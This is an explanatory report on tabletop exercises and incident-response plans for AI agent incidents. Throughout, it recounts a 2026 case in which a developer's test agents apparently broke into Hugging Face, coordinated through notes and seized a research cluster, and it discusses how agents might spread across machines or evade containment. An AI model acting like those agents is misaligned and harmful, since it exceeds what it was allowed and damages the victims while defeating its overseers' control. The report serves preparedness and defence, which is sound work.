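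Participants also wanted to know what the agents were trying to achieve, and said they needed to better understand a rogue agent's "psychology" to communicate with it. Outside reviewers could work out why agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI had kept records of the agents' messages and reasoning. Investigators might have no such records for agents running on an open model in unknown places. Under a response plan, whoever finds the agents' logs should preserve them and quickly get them to people who can read them.

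Two of the groups discussed the public. In the first turn, members mainly wanted to prevent panic. In the second turn, some wanted to enlist civilians in something like wartime civil defence, which might include destroying potentially dangerous machines. Others objected that people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed that the government would need a plan for what to tell people.

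Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks through which officials hoped to coordinate everything else. Even so, this problem has more historical support than most of the others, since WannaCry and NotPetya both left people without their usual email. Participants are unlikely to think of it during a two-hour conversation in which they can all hear one another. Organisers could test it by taking away the participants' usual means of communication halfway through.

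Every group said that stopping the agents would require international cooperation, including with China, and that the US and Chinese governments should have a private channel in place beforehand. Participants also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was distracted. A channel would help with deterrence too, and it would still be useful if China were the main suspect, so it arguably belongs on the no-regret list.

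### Is there really no plan?

Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted a detailed plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down. They said the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities such a plan required.

A simulation at a symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025 produced a similar complaint. The organisers' report, *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025), describes an emergency that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure followed, and then the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at every intellectual task. Participants played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign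 governments. They had to decide how far to trust the intelligence and what response would be proportionate. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and that it seemed impossible to write one that would cover every threat.

These are participants' impressions, and neither organisation reports checking them against existing plans. The United States has a national plan for cyber incidents, though participants in Cyber Storm did not understand it well. Someone who says there is no plan may mean that the existing plan does not cover AI agents, or may not know the plan. Not knowing the plan is quite likely in a group that includes no one from the department that helps run it.

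RAND's method also made it almost certain that the exercise would reveal gaps. The researchers set out to learn which capabilities and playbooks participants wished they had, and the notetakers recorded both those that participants asked for and those that the discussion only implied. The second turn also drew attention to gaps, because many participants thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible, so they talked about what somebody should have prepared earlier.

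To fill gaps in their preparations, participants wanted a shutdown plan, secure communications, backups for finance, food and health care, and rules of engagement for fighting an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. They also wanted people who could capture a copy of an AI model and analyse it quickly, but did not know whether these people should work for the government or be on call at AI companies, where most of the talent is. In each run, at least some participants expected to need AI for defence and wanted a plan to continue developing it during an attack. Commercial models refused to read Hugging Face's attack logs, which suggests that the plan should also cover access to existing AI.

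Smith and colleagues intended to run the scenario again with changes. Some participants might be able to trace the attack quickly or find the country's infrastructure already better protected, and others might receive a draft playbook to criticise. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether faster attribution leads to different decisions, which the first four alone cannot show. RAND has many opportunities to make such comparisons because its research centre on the subject has run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. The centre has published reports on only some of them.

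### Criminals and a national champion

RAND Europe later ran three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that each session had 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. That makes 45 to 60 officials in total, compared with 17 in Robot Insurgency.

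In the ministers' emergency, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, but no agents escaped or spread by themselves. The ministers' own government had funded and publicly supported FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, an equally capable open model with few safeguards appeared.

In the first turn, the ministers could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but doing so meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company and damaging what it regarded as a strategic asset. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on assessments that the developer volunteered and that might be biased. With the open model, the ministers lost even this limited leverage. To protect vulnerable systems, participants proposed, among other measures, restricting access to the AI model. This would have helped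 in the first turn but could do little about a model that anyone could download.

The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a larger version of a routine problem. They concluded that governments should agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national emergency. OpenAI's staff had a similar difficulty on 27 June, when they traced an alarm to an authorised test and saw no need to stop it. A threshold would have to cover awkward cases like that one, as well as define how many victims or how much damage counts as a crisis.

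National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so the ministers could not decide what to protect first. Participants in Robot Insurgency had the same problem when they looked for a list of things to unplug.

The European officials were more definite about communication than the Americans. They thought giving specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk would be more useful than issuing a general warning or staying silent. They found it harder to decide whether to share intelligence about the attacks with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. They wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly, because negotiating new ones took too long during the crisis. They also saw that a government can demand more information from an AI company it funds or buys from,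 but has to write that into the contract before anything goes wrong.

### Lawmakers against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, members of two US House committees took part in a wargame about a Chinese cyberattack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the wargame. CSIS wrote in its announcement, *Opening Remarks* (2026), that one purpose was to examine what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

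Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) lists three Republicans and two Democrats among the participants. Reporters received a summary of the scenario and heard the opening remarks, but had to leave before play began so that the lawmakers could speak freely. Most of what the public knows about their decisions therefore comes from the organiser.

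The scenario began in the summer of 2027 with a Chinese military exercise that effectively quarantined Taiwan. American intelligence then detected preparations for attacks on the ports, railways and airports that US forces would need. An AI agent called Red Kraken played China. CSIS had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented operations. The agent responded to what the lawmakers did, which made the exercise a full wargame.

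Both sides had a limited number of tokens to distribute over ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or data, such as the software that plans deliveries. A side won at a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. CSIS's *Red Kraken* gives this account of the three moves:

| Move | What the lawmakers did | What Red Kraken did |
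|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread their defences over traditional and AI targets | Concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days |
| 2 | Protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed | Attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and IT services |
| 3 | Continued to defend a wide range of targets | Attacked undefended AI logistics software, to corrupt the information behind decisions |

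CSIS concludes that an adaptive opponent can read a defender's priorities and move towards whatever the defender has neglected. That is plausible, but the result owes much to the game's rules. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the attacker can see the defence before it moves. If the defenders put two tokens on each of the ten targets, the attacker needs five to win a target and can win four. If the defenders put four tokens on each of five targets, the attacker needs three to win each empty target and can win all five. Spreading the defence is better by this count, but the defenders still lose some targets, so the lawmakers' losses are weak evidence that they chose badly.

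CSIS also writes that the wargame demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can imitate Beijing, but one session cannot demonstrate that, because nobody can compare the agent's moves with what Chinese commanders would have done. CSIS recommends that Congress pay for more wargames with AI opponents and work with organisations like itself, and it has an obvious interest in Congress doing so.

Michael McCaul, who led the lawmakers' participation, told the other participants before the game that cyberattacks would come first in any war and that China was three to five months behind the United States in AI. Afterwards he said that Taiwan was ill-prepared and that the government should consider including cyber weapons in its foreign military sales. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) records that he also wondered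 whether the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of AI agents to explore how an opponent might respond. These points are relevant to a wargame about China, but they have little to do with agents that no government controls.

### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies hold their own exercises but have published very little about them. *Scoop*, an Axios report of 9 October (Curi, 2026), describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin when agents escape from a test or when a criminal uses a model that is already available. Many people in the industry expect such an event within six to twelve months.

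The planning Curi describes is largely political. The executives expect the public to turn against AI and its leaders. They expected Democrats to gain power in the midterm elections, and assume the party would then move fast to shut AI down. They see obstacles to a shutdown, including an economy that depends on building data centres and the many open models people have already downloaded. Much of the work is educating members of Congress. The executives know that regulation cannot pass now, but want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

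OpenAI told Axios that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" covering a range of situations, and that it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. It is unclear from Curi's report whether the companies practise stopping their own models or answering a call from a victim, though they may well do so. OpenAI promised in August to settle who may pause an activity and who must notify affected outsiders, and an exercise would be a good way to check whether its staff know who those people are.

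Lawson (2026) objects in *The Day After 2* that cybersecurity policymakers have assumed for thirty years that a catastrophe is inevitable, that the public will panic, and that Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario persuades it to act sooner. In Lawson's account, news organisations then treat serious people's rehearsals of a disaster as evidence that it is coming.

He is right to object to that inference, and two of the Robot Insurgency groups were concerned with panic early on, which also fits his description. But an organisation can reasonably prepare for something it considers unlikely, and the 2026 intrusions are evidence of risk that does not depend on any scenario. The objection is strongest against a company that uses its own rehearsals to persuade legislators, because they cannot see how the company chose the scenario or what else it considered.

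### Which findings recur?

Some requests came up in more than one exercise, but the organisers' choices probably encouraged several of them:

| What participants wanted | Where it came up | What encouraged it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans or thresholds agreed in advance | Robot Insurgency, Europe, Washington simulation | RAND set out to find missing playbooks |
| Government access to independent AI expertise | Robot Insurgency, Europe | In Europe, only the developer could assess its model |
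| Better-protected infrastructure | Robot Insurgency, Europe | Both scenarios threatened infrastructure |
| Faster international cooperation | Robot Insurgency, Europe | Both threats crossed borders |
| Quick attribution | Robot Insurgency | The organisers withheld the culprit |

The need for AI expertise has the best support. American participants facing rogue agents and European participants facing criminals both raised it. Real events also support it, since the public still depends on OpenAI for much of what it knows about how the company's staff responded in July. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, also recommend that the American government expand its AI expertise and make infrastructure more resilient, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they too were writing for RAND.

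Attribution is the clearest example of a finding that depends on the scenario. It dominated Robot Insurgency but is missing from the main issues that Shamir and colleagues list, presumably because the European ministers knew from the start that criminals were using FlowGPT. Attribution is still a real problem, because the culprit is usually unknown when an incident begins, and the American scenario was more realistic in this respect.

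China's prominence in these exercises does not make it the most likely source of a real incident. The scenarios for the Washington simulation and the lawmakers' wargame both included China. RAND's exercise left the attacker unknown, but its participants had national security backgrounds, so it is hardly surprising that they thought of China.

So many exercises conclude that governments are unprepared that the conclusion is hard to interpret. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 RAND games about economic and social disruption and warns that such disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated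 virus. In Canada, a full-day exercise that the think tank CIGI held with the government's Privy Council Office led to a call for governments to act immediately, though CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents its findings as preliminary. Governments may be unprepared, but people who face an extreme emergency for two hours and are then asked what they lacked will list shortages almost regardless of how well prepared they are.

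A more specific weakness is that none of these exercises, as their organisers describe them, had a real AI developer respond to officials' requests. The officials discussed what they would ask of companies, and the companies made their own plans in private. The two sides would have to practise together to find out whether a developer would stop its agents when a government asked, how long that would take and what the developer would want to know first.

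## How have security teams' exercises been adapted to AI?

In June 2024, two years before the Hugging Face intrusion, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists took part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia among the participants, along with security firms, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the departments of defence and justice.

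The list includes no hospital, bank or water company. The AI company Scale AI hosted a second exercise, for which CISA brought in organisations that use AI to run critical infrastructure. They tried out a draft of CISA's playbook.

### What CISA rehearsed

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the same four objectives for both exercises. CISA wanted to explore what organisations could tell each other about an incident, examine how companies respond to one that unfolds in stages, find weaknesses in their response plans, and assess what government, industry and foreign partners needed from one another. These aims were reasonable for a first attempt, but an evaluator could not score them the way FEMA recommends, because an objective such as "explore" doesn't define what would count as failure.

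The first scenario had three modules. CyberScoop reported that CISA did not release their details at the time. CISA later published the scenario document, according to *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a WaterISAC notice for water companies. CISA's page on the series does not include a scenario for the second exercise.

The public descriptions mainly present AI as the target of attack. CISA wrote of an incident "involving an AI-enabled system", and an executive at Palo Alto Networks, one of the security firms present, spoke of simulating the compromise of a critical AI system. Clayton Romans, the CISA official responsible, told CyberScoop that an incident could also endanger a system that an AI had created. He told reporters for Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* that hackers could use AI to attack faster and more widely, but he gave this as a reason for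 holding the exercise. None of these accounts mentions agents spreading by themselves, and the participants do not seem to have practised for a company's own AI attacking someone else.

Romans said the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at the companies when an AI incident happens, and helped the companies do the same with the government. This may have been the exercise's most useful result. A participant from Cisco drew lessons that are harder to use, including the importance of collaboration, trust and regular exercises, which most participants probably believed in already.

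Participants disagreed about whether AI incidents are different enough to need their own exercises. Some told Axios that an attack on an AI system would require a different playbook from the usual hack. In *Thoughts*, a blog post about taking part, josephtlucas suspected that AI was just another technique and that existing procedures could adapt to it, even at a faster pace. josephtlucas praised the exercise but called "information sharing" too broad a problem to work on, and suggested starting from what each organisation lacks and what it fears will happen if it shares.

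Much of Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 intrusion supports josephtlucas's view, because the company contained the intrusion much as it would have any serious break-in. But an ordinary exercise would not have included an AI provider whose filters blocked analysis of the evidence, or an attack that turned out to come from another company's test.

### The Army's faster opponent

By 2026 the US Army was rehearsing the opposite case, with AI as the attacker. U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes half a day at the Pentagon on 27 April with 14 senior executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The Army called it AI Table Top Exercise 2.0. (The first, in September 2025, brought in about 15 chief executives and was not specifically about cyber defence.)

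The scenario was set in 2027, during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. An adversary was using AI to launch repeated waves of attacks on Army networks, and the attacks adapted to the Army's defences faster than people could respond. The executives had to suggest existing AI tools that would help, and ways to protect a mix of old and new systems that the Army had modernised unevenly.

Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a "wargame" that was run as a seminar. Each executive offered suggestions and then took questions from officers and officials. No simulated attack changed in response to what the executives said. The attacker's speed was part of the scenario, but nobody had to make decisions at that speed.

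Officials came away wanting to give defensive agents more freedom. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said AI was already very good at detecting intrusions and that the Army needed agents that could also stop them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, called it "just unrealistic" to tell people to patch faster. He wrote down 19 things to work on, none of them a product. The most important was a "risk continuum", a policy on how much an agent may do without a person's approval as the danger grows. Pugh thought the Army might accept more risk in wartime than in peacetime.

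Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the group also discussed luring and deceiving hostile agents, and which defensive processes could eventually run without people. In August, Pugh said his office had since identified about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to three projects, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. In one, Project Griffin, agents that detect attacks would also respond to them, with a human operator at first and "perhaps in the future even autonomously". Pugh acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions.

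The exercise was an efficient way to buy things quickly, but it provided much less evidence about automated defence. The organisers wrote into the scenario that people were too slow, so the participants could not have discovered it, and many of the companies advising the Army sell the kind of tool it was asking about. The exercise also did not test how often a defensive agent would disconnect the wrong system. This matters because precautionary shutdowns caused some of the damage during WannaCry, and an agent could order them much faster than a hospital manager could.

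### Nine questions after July 2026

After the July intrusion, the company that was attacked held a debrief in which security leaders from other organisations asked about 90 questions. The training organisation SANS used the debrief to write a readiness check of nine questions, each linked to something that had failed or nearly failed. SANS suggests going through the nine questions at a staff meeting. Its web page counts how many a team has answered and gives a readiness score.

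SANS writes that a team can put a clock on each answer. Grance and colleagues' distinction between exercises and tests is useful here, because a team can answer some of the questions by talking and others only by trying:

| Subject | What SANS asks | Would a discussion settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | If a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, would anyone be paged within an hour? | No, somebody has to set off an alert |
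| Investigation | How long would it take to build a reliable timeline from a quarter's worth of evidence? | No |
| Identity | What has one randomly chosen service account done in 90 days, and what can it reach? | No, but the check may be quick |
| Credentials | How long would it take to replace every credential, and when did the team last do it for real? | Only the second half |
| Model access | If the AI provider refused the team's evidence, could the team switch to a model it controls without a new purchase? | Partly, since the team still has to try the model |
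| Agent privilege | What limits the team's own agents, and do the limits hold? | Only the first half |
| Integrity | Could the team prove that nobody had tampered with its files? | No |
| Supplier's incident | Does the response plan cover a supplier's internal test that breaches the company? | Yes |
| Exercises | Has the team held a tabletop with two or more serious incidents in the same week? | Yes |

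(A service account is an account that software uses to log in, with no person behind it.)

So participants in a tabletop can fully answer only two of the nine questions. The other seven are still good injects, as long as the facilitator sends someone to look up the answer before the discussion continues.

The question about simultaneous incidents would change an exercise the most, because one serious incident can occupy everybody who knows how to run a response. The Conficker volunteers disagreed about whether they could have handled two worms at once. A tabletop would have been an easy way to find out, and to learn whether they had two people who could lead.

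Since the start of 2026, agents under test at several AI developers have broken into real organisations, so the supplier question no longer seems as far-fetched as it may have before. SANS wants the victim's plan to cover whom to call, what to ask for and what the company owes its own customers. An exercise on this subject therefore needs different participants, including someone who knows the supplier's contract and someone who can speak to customers.

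SANS thinks most organisations should arrange to rent a substitute model, rather than buy the hardware to run one, in case they meet refusals like those Hugging Face met. This partly answers a reader's question to Hugging Face about smaller organisations. SANS also wants teams to check the substitute for hidden behaviour, which it reports the attacked company had not yet done. A team that only discusses the model named in its playbook is unlikely to discover such behaviour.

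The page also has figures that would help an organiser decide how fast a scenario should move. SANS estimates that AI attackers gain extra access and move between machines about 47 times as fast as people do, so work that would take a person eight hours takes about ten minutes. But SANS also counts four days from the first reconnaissance in July to the full attack, most of them quiet. A scenario that moved fast from the start would leave out the days when staff could have noticed something, and one that stayed slow would never put them under pressure.

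SANS argues elsewhere that the defenders missed the attack at first because they had tuned their alerts for human attackers, so no single event looked serious enough to page anyone. This is a sensible reason to practise with several weak signals instead of one obvious alarm. However, SANS calls the July attack "a pattern, not a one-off" based on that single incident, and it sells courses on the skills that the questions test. SANS describes the check as a rough guide, not an audit, and a team that marks its own answers can easily be too generous.

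### A crowd of unknown agents

The consultancy Synergetic Solutions published something closer to a complete script, *The Edits Nobody Approved*, on 19 October 2026. It concerns Copperleaf Digital, an invented agency with 22 staff that runs websites for 12 clients on one shared platform. The participants play the founder, the head of delivery, an engineer and the person who looks after clients. Under Copperleaf's plan, the decision to switch off a shared feature belongs to a contractor who works there two days a week and whom no participant plays.

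It begins on a Wednesday at 10.15 am, when the engineer gets an alert about unusual traffic, writes "bots again" and goes back to work. The injects then arrive over the next two hours and forty minutes of story time:

| Minutes | What the team learns | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A client suspects a rival agency of copying its site | Whether to block the traffic on all 12 sites, and what evidence to save first |
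| 45 | The block works for 11 minutes, then the traffic returns from elsewhere | What the theory about the rival was based on |
| 70 | An account nobody remembers approving has changed a tool on a second site | Whether to reverse the change or leave it and study it |
| 85 | The contractor and the founder are both unreachable | Who else may switch the tool off for everyone |
| 100 | An unknown account has filled a third site's notes with what looks like a to-do list | Whether this is the same incident, and what to tell a volunteer who has asked about it in public |
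| 130 | The tool has contacted Copperleaf's internal systems, but the log does not record what came back | What the team knows, and whether the culprit's identity matters in the next hour |
| 160 | A client wants a yes or no on whether its members' data left | What the founder can honestly write |

Most of these decisions would come up in any break-in, but Synergetic Solutions has adapted the attacker. It is now a crowd of automated visitors that leave notes for one another and come back by another route within minutes. The engineer cannot tell whether they have one operator, several or none. The notes resemble the message boards of OpenAI's agents.

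The design handles time particularly well. When the first alert arrives, the suspicious account has had its extra permissions for three weeks and changed the tool two days earlier, so even a team that responds perfectly is late. The inject at 85 minutes is the one most organisations could use immediately, since the facilitator only has to declare somebody unreachable.

Like RAND's scenario, this one continues regardless of what participants decide. If they choose not to block the traffic at 20 minutes, the block still goes out at 45. The visitors therefore appear to adapt, but only to the decision the writers expected. Synergetic Solutions also tells participants that nobody is grading them. This probably makes them more honest, but it means the organisation has no score to compare with next year's.

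### When the agent is your own

In a second scenario from the same consultancy, the misbehaving agent belongs to the company itself. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) describes a booking-software firm of 35 people whose support agent starts changing the records of 19 customers. The agent may be malfunctioning, a customer may have tricked it, or an outsider may have stolen its credential, and the team has to act before it knows which. The roles include the engineer who owns the agent, the support lead and the chief executive. No one plays the provider of the agent's language model, although the provider might be able to help work out what happened.

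*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes shorter exercises from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies. In these one-hour role plays, an AI system fails where mistakes are dangerous, with or without an attacker. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for spotting faked videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave diplomatic consequences.

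Brennen reports that 95 per cent of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. Those incidents predate the agents of 2026, so the percentage may be quite different now, but the July intrusion was also unintentional on OpenAI's part. Brennen's most practical suggestion is a short-term containment plan. Finding out why an AI system went wrong can take weeks, so its owner should decide before deploying it whether to keep it running during the investigation. Facilitators could ask participants for that plan in the first five minutes of an exercise.

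### What national agencies have published

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommended drills for this kind of incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which it calls "SI agents", for "super intelligence". One single-sentence item recommends drills and simulations covering detection, response, recovery and reporting, but provides no scenario, roles or timetable.

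An exercise organiser could also check for other items in the guide. The agencies want developers to agree on criteria for how severe an incident is, write down their intended responses to defined scenarios, build ways to stop agents rapidly, and open a channel for outsiders to report trouble. They also define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but foreseeably could have. Such a category might have made OpenAI's alert of 27 June easier to escalate, although the agents had already gone further than a near miss by then.

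The guide covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The agencies exclude cases in which an attacker tricked the agent. In the booking-software scenario, however, nobody would know on the first morning whether the guide applied.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies did write mainly for organisations whose agents might escape, although two of their practices cover coordinating with affected parties and receiving reports from them. A company rehearsing the victim's role would get more from SANS's question about suppliers.

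On 1 December CISA and foreign agencies issued guidance on defending against attacks run by AI agents, and the Swiss, Italian and German authorities published similar alerts. Otto (2026) writes in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that these documents describe familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. This supports shortening the time between injects in an existing scenario, though the documents are advice on defence rather than exercises.

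Several large exercises have also added AI but published little about how. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that NATO's cyber defence centre had brought AI agents into Crossed Swords, which trains people for offensive operations. The organisers of Cyber Storm's 2026 edition named AI risks among the current threats, according to HSToday. An official from Cyber Shield, a National Guard exercise, told DefenseScoop (2026) that this year's edition included AI "to a certain extent" but declined to elaborate.

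Cyber Shield has the clearest published arrangement for feedback. Within 30 days, each team receives a report on its strengths and weaknesses against the exercise's objectives, which it can use to plan a year's training. CSIS scored the lawmakers' wargame in July by counting tokens on targets, which measures how players divided their resources, not how well they handled an incident. CSIS recommends that future games vary the warning time and how far private companies cooperate. Either change would also suit a security team's exercise.

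### What no published design tests

A search of material published up to early December 2026 found no exercise for security teams in which AI agents copy themselves, along with the model that runs them, from one organisation's machines to another's. RAND's Robot Insurgency comes closest, but its participants advise a president rather than defend a network of their own. Some organisations may be practising for this in private, since CISA and the military publish only part of what they do.

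The search also found no design that measures how long a real AI provider takes to stop its agents after a victim calls. CISA's 2024 exercise included the companies needed for such a test, but its stated objectives cover only what they would share and don't mention what they would switch off. The search found no published design in which the defenders' own automated tools make a mistake. That seems an obvious inject for the Army now that it is considering letting such tools act alone.

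Every exercise design found puts its participants on one side of the incident. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were for a time investigating the same agents, each unaware that the other was doing so. To rehearse that, an organiser would need two teams in separate rooms, neither knowing that the other was part of the exercise.

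## How would agents on many machines be contained?

An organisation that finds AI agents in its network will probably start with the plan it wrote for human intruders. In the United States, such plans often draw on two federal documents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) gives general advice from the standards agency NIST for organisations of almost any kind. *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (CISA, 2021) gives civilian federal agencies a procedure with checklists. Both describe much the same sequence of work.

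### From alarm to recovery

Somebody first has to detect the incident, perhaps through an automatic alert, a user's complaint or a call from a supplier. Responders then analyse it to establish whether it is real, which machines and accounts it affects, and how the intruder got in. Next they contain it so that it spreads no further. They then remove what the intruder left behind by deleting malicious software, closing accounts and rebuilding machines. Finally they recover by reconnecting and testing the rebuilt machines and watching for the intruder's return.

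Responders usually go through these steps more than once. If they find new signs of the intruder during containment, CISA tells them to return to the analysis. Intruders often keep several ways into a network and can return to areas responders have already cleaned, so CISA wants responders to account for every way in before they start removing anything. OpenAI's repair of its server in early July 2026 fell short of this.

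Nelson and colleagues explain why NIST rewrote its advice. When the previous edition came out in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and most were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition advises organisations to share lessons during the response instead of waiting until the end. It also drops most of the practical instructions, because the details change too quickly for a fixed document, and refers readers to CISA's playbooks for examples. Those playbooks follow the 2012 edition, so organisations that want step-by-step help are still using the older model. Most of the newer plans for AI also keep that model's names for the stages.

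Two parts of CISA's procedure work less well when the intruder is an AI agent. The first is checking whether suspicious activity is something the organisation has authorised, such as an administrator installing updates from home. OpenAI's responders made essentially this check on 27 June and correctly found that the activity came from an authorised test, but nobody had authorised what the agents were doing in the test. Knowing who is logged in is often enough when it's a trusted employee, but when it's an agent, responders also have to ask whether anyone told it to do this.

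The second is the playbook's scope, which covers confirmed malicious activity and excludes incidents that seem to result only from unintentional behaviour. An agency under attack from another organisation's runaway test would presumably use the playbook anyway, because the attack would look like any other intrusion. But an agency whose own agent had got out of control might decide that the playbook didn't apply. The NIST guide avoids this problem by using a legal definition of an incident that includes any violation of security policy, intentional or not.

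Nelson and colleagues also want organisations to give outsiders a way to report possible incidents. Their example is someone calling to say that one of the organisation's computers is attacking them. Readers in 2025 probably pictured a hijacked server, but the example fits equally well the call Hugging Face could have made to OpenAI if it had known whose agents it was dealing with.

### Cut the intruder off, or watch?

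Responders who disconnect the first compromised server they find will limit the damage there, but the intruder may notice and continue from a machine they haven't found. If they wait and watch, they may learn how far the intruder has spread, but they also give it time to spread further.

CISA leans towards learning more before containing an intruder. It advises responders to build as complete a picture as possible and to avoid "tipping off" the intruder, for example by telephoning the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them, but also to weigh this against the risk of leaving the intruder in place. Nelson and colleagues describe the choice as a balance between recovering quickly and investigating thoroughly, and don't say which should usually take priority.

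Some teams try to get both benefits by diverting the intruder into a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can study it. CISA restricts this to advanced teams. Nelson and colleagues want the legal department to discuss it first, because an intruder that responders deliberately leave running could gain more access or reach other systems.

OpenAI's response in July 2026 gives reasons both to investigate first and to act quickly. Its quick repair on 5 July, made before its leaders understood what the agents were doing, didn't hold. On 19 July, its hours of investigation gave the agents time to take over a research cluster. OpenAI does not describe that delay as a decision to watch the agents, but it helped them as much as a deliberate delay would have.

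The case for cutting intruders off early is probably stronger when they are agents. At the speed SANS estimates for AI attackers, watching them for an hour lets them do as much as a human intruder could in nearly six working days. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be far too high for the old habit of watching first to remain safe.

A developer investigating its own agents also has less to gain from watching them live, because it can save the transcripts of their reasoning and messages, stop the agents, and read the transcripts afterwards. The outside reviewers of the July intrusion learned the agents' motive from such transcripts. A victim doesn't have these records unless the agents leave some behind, so it gains more from watching, but it is also the one harmed while the agents keep running.

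### Plans written for AI

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project of the standards organisation OASIS Open. In *Defending AI Systems*, a November 2025 post, it argued that traditional playbooks were not designed for AI systems that increasingly act without supervision. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) keeps the familiar stages but changes what responders do in them. To contain an incident, they can remove an agent's tools, restore an earlier version of the model, limit how many requests it handles, or require a person to approve its actions.

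These measures are useful because most are milder than disconnecting a server. A company could stop its support agent from changing customers' records but let it keep answering questions. But only the organisation that runs the agent can use them. A hospital with somebody else's agents in its network cannot take away their tools and must isolate its own machines instead.

CoSAI also provides a sample table of duties. An AI engineer takes the model offline, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, and legal and compliance staff are consulted. Consulting people usually means asking them before acting, and late on a weekend night, reaching a lawyer could take longer than the rest of the process. CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the table, and this entry would be a good one to change first.

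The types of incident CoSAI lists in its summary are mostly attacks on AI systems, bad or biased output, and people misusing AI. An agent that breaks into another organisation on its own initiative doesn't fit any of them well.

Japan's AI Safety Institute has taken a more conceptual approach. Its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) sorts situations by how well people can observe an AI system and how well they can control it. In the best case, they can do both. If they can only observe it, they will recognise the problem but be unable to intervene. If they can only control it, they won't know the cause and will tend to shut down more than they need to. The institute calls the case in which they can do neither an unmanaged situation.

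The AI Safety Institute is right to worry about excessive shutdowns, since precautionary ones added to the disruption during WannaCry. It also points out that an AI incident often looks like an ordinary cyber incident until later analysis suggests AI was involved. Staff are therefore unlikely to open a separate AI playbook in the first hours, so it makes sense that the institute presents its framework as an extension of existing plans. The institute suggests that AI could eventually judge how far an incident has spread and how to limit it. That would save time, but an AI system that misjudged the spread could cause the excessive shutdown the institute wants to avoid.

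Neither framework settles when an incident becomes an emergency that a company cannot handle alone. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found that AI companies' published safety frameworks did not agree on how to escalate a risk.

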